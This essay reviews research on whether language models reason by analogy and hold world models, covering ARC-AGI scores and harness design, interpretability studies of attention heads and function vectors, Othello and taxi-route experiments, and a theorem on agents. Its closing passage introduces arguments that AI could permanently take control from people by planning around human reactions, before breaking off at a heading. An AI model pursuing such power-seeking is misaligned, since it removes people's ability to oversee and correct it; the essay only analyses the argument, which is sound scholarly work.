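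The design somewhat favours people, because Chen and colleagues chose things people would recognise and, where several rules fit, count the one people find most natural as correct. A right answer also doesn't prove that the solver saw the distant analogy. The most abstract puzzle represents Kepler's second law, by which the line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of six participants solved it, and Chen and colleagues expect many readers to find it far-fetched. But a solver could get the answer just by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same.

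### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Scores on Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, have risen quickly. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for any program that solved more than 85 percent of a hidden set, and the best program solved about 54 percent. Soon afterwards, an early version of o3 scored 76 percent at a low effort setting and 88 percent at a high one, on a different set of 100 puzzles. People averaged 64 percent on the public puzzles, which are somewhat easier than the competition's. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 scored about 23 percent at medium effort, and OpenAI's launch table of September 2026 lists 95.0 percent for the later GPT-6 Astra.

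A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC data. By the company's account, it solved about 76 percent of the public puzzles with two attempts at each. It reached only 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so this approach works less well on the harder set.

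The competition's organisers raise a similar concern about large models in their technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They argue that the reasoning of leading models is still limited by the knowledge the models have acquired, and that this creates new forms of contamination. A developer can raise a score without access to the hidden puzzles by training a model on thousands of similar ones. The 95.0 percent score could reflect better abstraction, more training on similar puzzles or both, and it isn't possible to tell which from the score alone.

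ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed grids with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

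If the human benchmark is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. The human benchmark comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so it is demanding. People solved every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

The leading models all scored below 1 percent at launch. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Within six months, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one official test and 99.9 percent in another. Both tests used the same games and differed mainly in what the model could remember.

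### What a harness adds

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In a game, it shows the model each new screen, records earlier moves and sends the model's chosen action back to the game. It also determines what information the model still has when it chooses its next action.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a list of moves with brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. If the model worked out on move 5 that a key opens only doors of its own colour, but didn't put this in its notes, it would have to work out the rule again on move 6. Much later, the moves that revealed the rule might also be missing from the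 record.

OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its earlier reasoning and the software summarised the record, instead of cutting it off, when it grew too long. OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction". Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows how the scores changed with the amount of reasoning the model could do.

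| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness, presumably because the model had to keep reconstructing what it had already worked out, but it made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

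Whether the higher score reflects the model's own ability depends on what the harness contributes. Some harnesses contain a person's solution. With a handwritten harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet rules out such harnesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark, as long as testers report the settings and their cost.

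This distinction is sensible because letting a model remember its earlier thoughts gives it no extra information about the games, and the human players could remember theirs. Astra's 99.9 percent is therefore the better estimate of what it can learn from a new game, while the 62.7 percent it scored on the Standard harness partly measures how well it takes notes. Press reports compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it is comparable only with Astra's 62.7 percent. That is still an eightfold increase between two models released within months of each other.

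An unintended rule is also less likely to succeed in the games than on a single test grid. A player has to act on its rule many times, and later levels, which count for more, require a deeper grasp of how the game works. A rule that only happened to fit the first level would soon lead to extra moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, which would be hard to do with rules like Gemini's sorting by colour number. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the games' workings as logical rules and used its own shorthand to plan.

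Researchers could compare those written rules with the ones the designers built into the games, as Beger and colleagues did for ConceptARC. They could then alter a game so that the two sets of rules lead to different moves. The Standard harness is better suited to this because outsiders cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

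## What happens inside a model that solves an analogy

The rule a model states may not describe how it found its answer, so researchers have also studied the calculations inside models. They have found that some models complete simple patterns by using roles such as "first item", regardless of which words fill them. They haven't shown that models solve harder analogies in the same way. Which parts of a model produce its answers also seems to depend partly on the format of the question.

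### Attention heads, probes and patches

A language model represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then brings in information mainly from those with the highest weights. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, for a total of 5,120 heads.

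A probe is a small separate program trained to predict a fact from these vectors. To find out whether a model represents "hot, cold; big, small" as a list of opposites, researchers could record its vectors for many lists of opposites and many lists of synonyms, train a probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe can distinguish opposites from synonyms in the new lists, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. For example, the vectors probably also contain the fact that "hot" has three letters, which plays no part in completing the list.

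Patching tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one attention head's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. They can also switch a head off, which they call ablation.

### A circuit for ABA patterns

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used these methods to study patterns made of random tokens. Taylor Webb, who led the 2023 study of GPT-3, is one of the authors. A typical problem looks like this:

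```
iac     ilege   iac
ptest   yi      ptest
ks      ixe     ?
```

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the rows had followed an ABB pattern, the answer would have been "ixe". Because the tokens are random, the model can't find the answer by recalling which ones usually occur together. Llama 3.1 70B got 95 percent of these problems right, and Yang and colleagues describe three stages in how it did so:

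1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens within each row. At the second "iac", they give most weight to the first "iac" and pass on its position in the row instead of the token itself. This marks the last item of the row as an A. The same happens with "ptest".
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work at the end of the unfinished row. They look back at the last items of the complete rows, both marked A, and predict that the next item will be an A too.
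3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that has the role A in the unfinished row, which is "ks", and copy it into the answer.

To check the first stage, the researchers used prompts in which the same token had different roles. The rows "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac" end in the same token, but it is an A in the first row and a B in the second. If a head recorded only the token, copying its activity at that point from one prompt to the other would change nothing. But copying the activity of the abstraction heads moved the model towards the answer that the other rule required.

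Ablation showed that the model needed these heads. As the researchers switched off the most influential heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all of the least influential heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The researchers also trained a probe to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens, and it was more than 98 percent accurate on a different set. The heads' outputs were not purely abstract, however, because they kept some traces of the particular tokens.

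This is strong evidence that Llama used a rule that doesn't depend on particular words, but the rule is very simple. The model only has to decide whether to copy the first item of the row or the second. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template of this general kind. An ABA pattern has nothing like the connected systems of causes that Gentner considered central to a good analogy.

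Yang and colleagues found the three kinds of head in all the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, but GPT-2 models did badly at the task and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. They also found the three stages when Llama solved letter-string problems and word analogies based on opposites or synonyms. The heads that mattered for ABA patterns tended to matter for letter strings too, but their overlap with the heads for word analogies was low or negative. Llama seems to reuse a general strategy with partly different components for different tasks, which is weaker than having one general mechanism for analogy.

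### More examples, stronger signals

A model that fails with one example but succeeds with ten may have built a new method from the examples, or it may already have had the method and needed a clearer signal. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* supports the second explanation for ABA patterns. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model, got 17 percent right after one complete row and 99 percent after ten. Mostly the same attention heads led each stage as rows were added, while the causal effect of the leading induction head grew as much as eightfold.

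The study then copied activity from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one or none. The table shows Gemma's accuracy on ABA patterns.

| Activity copied | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| Induction heads | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| Induction heads, from a prompt with different tokens | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| All available stages | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% | 0.5% |

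The fourth row has the largest gains, but the two prompts shared tokens, so the retrieval heads may have carried over part of the answer. The third row is better evidence about the rule, because a prompt with entirely different tokens can't supply the answer. In that row, the induction heads still raised accuracy from 16.5 to 54 percent. Gemma could therefore apply the rule in many cases where it had failed to pick up a strong enough signal from one example, so its score with one example understated what the later stages could do.

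The same study included the letter strings mentioned earlier, on which small models were less accurate going backwards in the alphabet than forwards. The table shows how often these models got all three letters right when the last letter had to move forwards (successor) or the first letter backwards (predecessor).

| | Successor, two examples | Successor, ten | Predecessor, two | Predecessor, ten |
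|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 89.0% | 99.8% | 17.6% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 100% | 64.4% | 100% |

Extra examples helped most with the predecessor rule. In Gemma, the leading induction and retrieval heads were the same as for ABA patterns, and they also grew stronger with more examples. The leading abstraction heads differed, which makes sense because finding that d follows c is a different task from finding that two tokens match.

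The letter-string test can't show why the predecessor rule was harder. It measured the heads only on problems that Gemma answered correctly, and only four pairs of two-example predecessor prompts were usable for studying the retrieval heads. It also didn't include copying activity from letter-string prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer, so it is unknown whether a stronger signal would have corrected the wrong answers.

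### Equal scores from different mechanisms

Patching can reveal differences between models that an ordinary test score misses. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In some training sets, any token could be an A or a B, while in others, half the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B. Training sets with this fixed split allow a shortcut. If the last token of the complete row belongs to the A group, the rule must be ABA, so the model can answer with the first token of the unfinished row without comparing any tokens.

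Both kinds of model were almost perfect on new problems like those in their training. To tell them apart, Li and Webb changed the activity at the last token of the complete row:

new activity = old activity − average for ABA + average for ABB

If the model represents the role separately from the token, this should make it treat an ABA row as ABB. The model did so in 98 percent of cases when tokens could take either role in training, and almost never when each token had a fixed role.

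Li and Webb also gave the models variant problems in which the A and B groups swapped roles. Models trained on fixed roles with a small vocabulary failed these problems, as expected if they relied on the shortcut. The behavioural results therefore matched the internal ones, which supports using variant problems to detect shortcuts. But Li and Webb knew which change would reveal the shortcut because they had introduced it themselves, whereas testers of a commercial model usually have to guess.

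A model can also change how it solves analogies while its score stays the same. Models with very small vocabularies first reached high accuracy using token statistics, and developed abstract roles only after much more training. More varied training data made the roles appear sooner. When a model with 100 tokens first became accurate, the intervention worked 5 percent of the time with two rules and 95 percent of the time with ten.

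These small models reproduced only part of the circuit in Llama. They had abstraction heads but no induction or retrieval heads, and they applied the rule differently. A simple network with no attention heads also passed the intervention test. The test can detect a role that affects the answer, but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

### Function vectors and the format of a question

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the signal that tells a model which relation to apply. They took prompts with examples such as "hot → cold, big → small" and scrambled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a relation. Then they replaced one head's activity with its average from intact prompts and measured:

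effect of head = P(right answer, with patch) − P(right answer, without patch)

For example, if patching a head raised the probability of "dirty" as the opposite of "clean" from 5 to 25 percent, its effect would be 20 percentage points. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects to make a "function vector" for each task.

Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples made models perform the task. Across six tasks, including opposites and translation into French, it raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and that of Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

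A function vector differs from a step in the parallelogram model of analogy. If one fixed step v led from every word to its opposite, then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot. Adding these equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero and "hot" would be its own opposite. A function vector avoids this problem because it triggers further processing in later layers, where the result can depend on the word.

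GPT-J's vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was 'The word "x" means', the vector raised the share of completions that gave the opposite of x from 1.5 to 55.2 percent. This suggests that the vector carries the relation from one format to another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested larger changes of format in *Causality ≠ Invariance* and found that much less carried over. They used seven relations, each with English examples, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across open-ended and multiple-choice formats, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

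The researchers then searched for heads whose activity was similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a "concept vector". In one test, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a mixture of opposites and French translations to continue from "salty". The table shows which token gained the most probability when the researchers added each kind of vector for opposites.

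| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French word (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

In this one example, the function vectors carried the language or layout of their source along with the relation, while the concept vectors carried only the relation. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched. But the two kinds came from largely different attention heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, the 20 strongest heads of each kind had none in common, and the 100 strongest had only six in common.

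These results limit what the three-stage circuit shows. Yang and colleagues found that their induction heads were nearly the same as the heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two measures. They changed the tokens in their problems but kept the layout, so the induction heads could generalize across words and still depend on format. The two studies used different tasks, so this possibility needs a direct test.

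Adding a vector also doesn't show that a model normally relies on a signal of that strength. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a function vector for ABA patterns raised Gemma's accuracy on prompts with no examples from 1 percent to only 2 percent at its original size, but to 86 percent when enlarged 25 times. Switching off the retrieval heads cut accuracy from 86 to 13 percent, so the vector worked through the later part of the circuit.

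### What probes find and what models say

McGovern and colleagues compared what probes could detect inside small Llama models with the models' answers when prompted. Besides the proverb stories, they used rhetorical parallels from 80 Latin sermons by Augustine. In one, "satiety might thirst" parallels "strength might be weakened", because in each a quality suffers its own opposite. The probe or model had to rank the true matches above other passages. The table uses the same ranking score as before, which has a maximum of 1.

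| | Probe on Llama 1B | Llama 1B when asked | GPT-5.2 when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical parallels | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Story analogies | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama encodes rhetorical parallels but can't use this information when prompted. Their own control makes this doubtful. Parallel passages are usually close together in a sermon, and a program given only the distance between passages scored 0.98, higher than the probe of Llama's vectors. Adding the vectors to the distance barely changed the result. The probe's success may therefore come largely from information about each passage's position.

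The comparison also favoured the probe. It was trained on labelled examples, and its vectors came from whole sermons, so they could include each candidate's position. The prompted models were given the candidates in random order, which removed that clue, and had to score 20 of them in a fixed format. A model with 1 billion parameters may struggle with that format regardless of how much information about rhetoric it encodes.

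The probe found little in the stories, since comparing the vectors without any training scored 0.32. The information may still have been present, because the probe was deliberately simple and received an average over all the tokens in a story, which may lose the order of events. A more powerful probe might find more, but it might also learn to solve the analogies itself.

Even a probe that detects the right information can't show that the model uses it. Opiełka and colleagues found that the activity of concept heads identifies the relation across formats. But when they patched heads from one format to another, the function-vector heads again restored the right answers. The concept heads represented the relation most clearly but contributed little to the answer.

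### How a surface error can hide an abstract rule

Many parts of a model add to the score of each possible next token, so an abstract mechanism can work correctly and still lose. Suppose the mechanism adds 2 to the score of the right answer, while word association adds 3 to the score of a wrong one. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the right answer is:

e² / (e² + e³) = 27 percent

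If the association adds only 1, the probability rises to 73 percent, although the abstract mechanism hasn't changed. This could explain why unrelated words misled GPT-4 and Claude 3 on problems they could solve without words, but only the models' developers can patch them to check. Yang and colleagues point out that people's reasoning also depends on its content, so a mechanism can be influenced by surface form and still be like a person's.

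A model can have an abstract mechanism for solving analogies and still fail in most of the ways that critics report, because word association can override the mechanism. If this happens often, the mechanism is unreliable. To find out whether it explains a particular failure, researchers need to look inside the model when it fails. Most of the patching evidence comes from prompts that models answered correctly, because the effect of a patch is easier to measure on those prompts.

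Shuffled alphabets would be a good first test. If an open model's induction heads encoded the relation "next letter" but its later layers produced the wrong letter, the model would be failing to look up the letter, much as Webb and colleagues argue GPT-4 does. If the heads never encoded that relation, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would fit better.

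## Whether language models form a usable model of the world

To plan, a system must predict what will happen if it acts, which completing a list of opposites doesn't require. It therefore needs a world model, an internal representation of how situations change. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained only to predict sequences acquires one. Experiments on small models show that it can, but also that a model can predict sequences almost perfectly without acquiring one. Much seems to depend on how varied the training data are.

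The claim that a language model "has a world model" can mean several things. In a model that gives driving directions, the car's location may be readable, meaning that a probe can find it in the model's vectors. The location may also be used, meaning that altering it inside the model changes the directions to match. Finally, the model's map of the streets may be coherent enough to plan with, so that the model can find another route when a road is closed. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, asks for coherence. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, quotes his definition of world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of the things in some part of the world.

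### Othello-GPT and the board it never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player needs to know the current board to tell whether a move is legal, and a list of past moves doesn't show it directly.

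Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. They also trained a copy on games that never opened with the move C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02 percent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

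They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's vectors. The best linear probe, the simplest kind, was wrong about 20 percent of the time, and a slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. The complex probe wasn't working out the board by itself, because its error rate was at least 25 percent on an untrained copy of the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a linear probe is enough if it is trained to identify the current player's discs instead of black or white ones.

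To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues altered the vectors until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. Changing a square makes some moves legal and others illegal. In 1,000 cases, they counted the illegal moves that the model then predicted and the legal moves that it left out. It averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06. A model that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would have had no way to work out the legal moves on these boards.

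Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After the models were trained on Othello moves, a method that needed no labelled examples matched their vectors to the layout of the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. So there is strong evidence that these models represent the board. But Othello is a small world with exact rules, and Othello-GPT only had to learn legal moves.

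### Accurate directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking one move at a time is too easy a test. They imagine a version of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high, where a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

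Their own tests examine longer continuations. Suppose "north, east" and "east, north" bring a taxi to the same corner. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. If two routes lead to different corners, it should allow some continuations after one route that it rules out after the other.

Vafa and colleagues built turn-by-turn directions from records of taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained some models on the shortest routes, some on the shortest routes with random changes to imitate traffic, and some on random routes. All the models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest. Vafa and colleagues then created detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, making sure it could still reach the destination.

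| Trained on | Probe finds the current corner | Same corner, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | Detour on 1 turn in 10 | Detour on half the turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The car's location could be read from all of these models, but the shortest-route model was unreliable at planning routes with detours. Even a detour on one turn in 100 cut its share of valid routes to 69 percent.

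Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the models' routes implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even so, the map from the random-route model had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to be flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into true routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain how distorted the model's map was.

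Yet the random-route model coped with detours very well, so a map can evidently have faults and still be good enough to plan with. It had an advantage because its training routes wandered all over the city, whereas a model trained on shortest routes had no examples of a driver going the wrong way. The score for "same corner, same continuations" is also strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route and not after the other. A model that treated 97.7 percent of continuations consistently, with independent errors, would score only 50 percent (0.977³⁰ = 0.50).

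Two Othello models trained by Li and colleagues got very different results on the same tests. The model trained on random games scored 98 percent on the test of whether a model allows the same continuations from the same board, and at least 96 percent of its games stayed legal however many of its moves the testers replaced. The model trained on about 112,000 games by expert players scored zero on the first test, and only 5 percent of its games stayed legal when the testers replaced one move in ten. The expert games were less varied and far fewer, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

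Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. The researchers then gave it two differently worded sets of clues that allowed the same seatings, and asked whether each of five further statements was consistent with each set. GPT-4's answers for the two sets matched on all five statements in only 21 percent of cases, even though it could reason step by step. That works out at about 73 percent agreement per statement (0.73⁵ = 0.21), so strict scoring doesn't explain away the inconsistency. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be much more consistent.

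### Predicted orbits and the law of gravity

Newton identified the force behind the planetary motions that Kepler could already predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits has also learned the force behind them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

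The researchers then trained the model further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the two masses and the distance. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best described the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. When they trained a system on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

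That comparison is somewhat unfair to the orbit model. In Newton's equations, a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path around the sun. A list of positions therefore gives almost no information about a planet's mass, unless the sun's slight movement or some pattern in the simulated systems reveals it, and no model could work out the force without the mass. The missing mass probably doesn't explain the whole failure, though. For our own solar system, the model's further training included 1 percent of the true forces, which should have been enough to set a scale for each planet, but its predictions of the other forces were still poor.

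Vafa and colleagues suggest that such models learn only as much of the world as their training task requires. In one example, a token moves left or right along a line of five positions. The three middle positions allow the same moves, and the models tended to treat positions like these as the same. For Othello, they trained a model to write out the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but its faulty board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one.

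Researchers gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained models to predict the labels from lists of moves. A model that relies on the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. A transformer, the design behind GPT models, did so 70 percent of the time with prior Othello training and 71 percent without it. Four other designs improved with that training, from a range of 23 to 47 percent to a range of 56 to 68 percent. A model may therefore use the board well in the game it was trained on but make little use of it in a new task, which is a serious shortcoming if understanding has to carry over to new cases.

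### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from behaviour. They ask what an agent must have learned if it can achieve a wide range of goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, which is more than a picture of the current state such as Othello-GPT's board. They assume the following:

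- The environment has a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state, and it doesn't choose its actions at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90 percent as often as a perfect agent.

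Under these assumptions, an observer who sets goals and watches the agent's choices can estimate every probability P in the environment, with an error no greater than:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 for goals of up to 10 steps and at most 0.07 for goals of up to 100. An agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one must still contain an accurate model if it can manage goals of 1,000 steps, because the error is then at most 0.03. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be larger than the probability itself. If an event has a probability of one in 1,000, the error can be as large as about 0.005 for 100-step goals with δ = 0.1, which is five times the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

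A lamp that is either on or off shows how the proof works. Pressing its switch when it is off turns it on with a probability of 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. Pressing the switch when it is on does nothing, and a reset button always turns it off. The lamp starts on, and the observer gives the agent a choice between two goals. If the agent presses the reset button first, it succeeds if at most r of the next ten switch presses light the lamp. If it presses the switch first, it succeeds if more than r of them do. The agent can't influence how many presses work, so it does best by picking the goal it is more likely to achieve.

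| r | At most r presses work | More than r presses work | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Switch |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Switch |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Reset |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Reset |

The observer raises r one step at a time and sees a perfect agent change its first action at r = 7. This happens only if the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses instead of ten, the change comes at r = 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are almost equally likely, so its point of change is less exact, which is why the formula includes δ.

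The theorem does not apply to agents that only pursue goals for the next moment. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain a world model. For example, if an agent only ever has to get the lamp on at the next moment, it should press the switch of an unlit lamp whether the switch works 10 percent of the time or 90 percent. Its choices therefore don't depend on that probability and can't be used to infer it.

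A further test applied the method to an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

Later work has relaxed the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half. An agent that chooses at random must therefore still learn its environment, though the observer's estimate is less accurate. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires an agent to do well only on average over a particular set of tasks. Such an agent contains a partial world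 model with limited error, which is closer to what one could expect of a real system.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof relies mainly on the assumption that the agent is competent. The lamp goals are close to bets on how often the switch works, and an agent wouldn't be expected to win them at every value of r without information about that probability. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only n goals of this type, a tiny share of all possible goals, and that many other sets of tasks would probably also work. It is harder to determine which real systems are competent enough for the theorem to apply.

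The taxi models pursue only one kind of goal, and a system can learn to do that well without an accurate map. The theorem also implies that an agent without an accurate model must fail at some multi-step goals, and reaching a destination after repeated detours is a natural place to look for such failures. The taxi results and the theorem are therefore consistent, although people could easily cite them on opposite sides.

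Richens and colleagues didn't test a language model, and people use these models in a world that has no fixed list of states and can't be fully observed. A system may also be competent in only one area, such as writing software, and any world model that the theorem guarantees would then cover only that area. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

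### Planning with predicted consequences

A record of someone using a computer alternates between what appears on the screen and what the person does next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a system learns how to behave by predicting the next action in such a record, and learns what actions lead to by predicting the next screen. On this account, ordinary next-token training can produce a world model if the text contains enough actions and their results.

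*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, an agent that uses a language model to predict what a web page would show after each possible click and then chooses among the predicted results. It did better on the WebArena benchmark than agents that only reacted to the current page. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, but worthless predictions are unlikely to have helped, so the language model's knowledge of websites seems coherent enough for short plans. The survey leaves open whether knowledge from text is enough for reliable planning in more complex environments.

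Developers can also train a language model to predict the consequences of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates how a computer terminal, a search engine or a software project would respond to an agent's action. Its developers report that the simulations are accurate and useful for training other agents. When it simulates a search engine, the model has the answer the agent is looking for, and its written reasoning includes checks that the invented results don't reveal it. This shows what a model can do when trained for the purpose, but not that a world model emerges from ordinary text prediction.

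A long task also requires the system to keep its picture of the situation up to date. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) identifies this as the main point in dispute. It compares language models that act turn by turn with an agent trained inside an explicit model of the same environment. A language model had extracted the rules for that explicit model from a description. The paper cautions that its results don't prove that sequence prediction is inherently limited.

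The ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence about current systems. GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games efficiently, which is hard to explain unless it had a usable model of each game. But its score was much lower when the software discarded its earlier reasoning. Much of its model of each game was apparently in the text it wrote while playing, and Astra had to rebuild part of that model whenever the text was discarded.

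Even an exact world model doesn't guarantee a good plan. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model worked out the rules of small environments from records of actions and observations. It correctly inferred from unlabelled numbers that one environment consisted of a stack of blocks and a hand holding one of them, but in other environments it often mistook the agent's position for part of the scenery. In a task called Four rooms, 40 of 49 exact models led to an average reward of 0.049, when the best possible was 0.639. The paper attributes the low reward to the planner, which had limited time to search and had to track things it couldn't see. A tester who looked only at the reward would have wrongly blamed the rules.

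## What arguments about AI risk require

The best-known argument that AI could permanently take control away from people depends on systems that can predict how people will react and plan around those reactions. Arguments about misuse, accidents and growing reliance on AI require much less understanding, and poor understanding makes some of these dangers worse. The evidence on analogies and world models therefore matters much more to the argument about losing control than to the others.

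### Carlsmith's power-seeking argument

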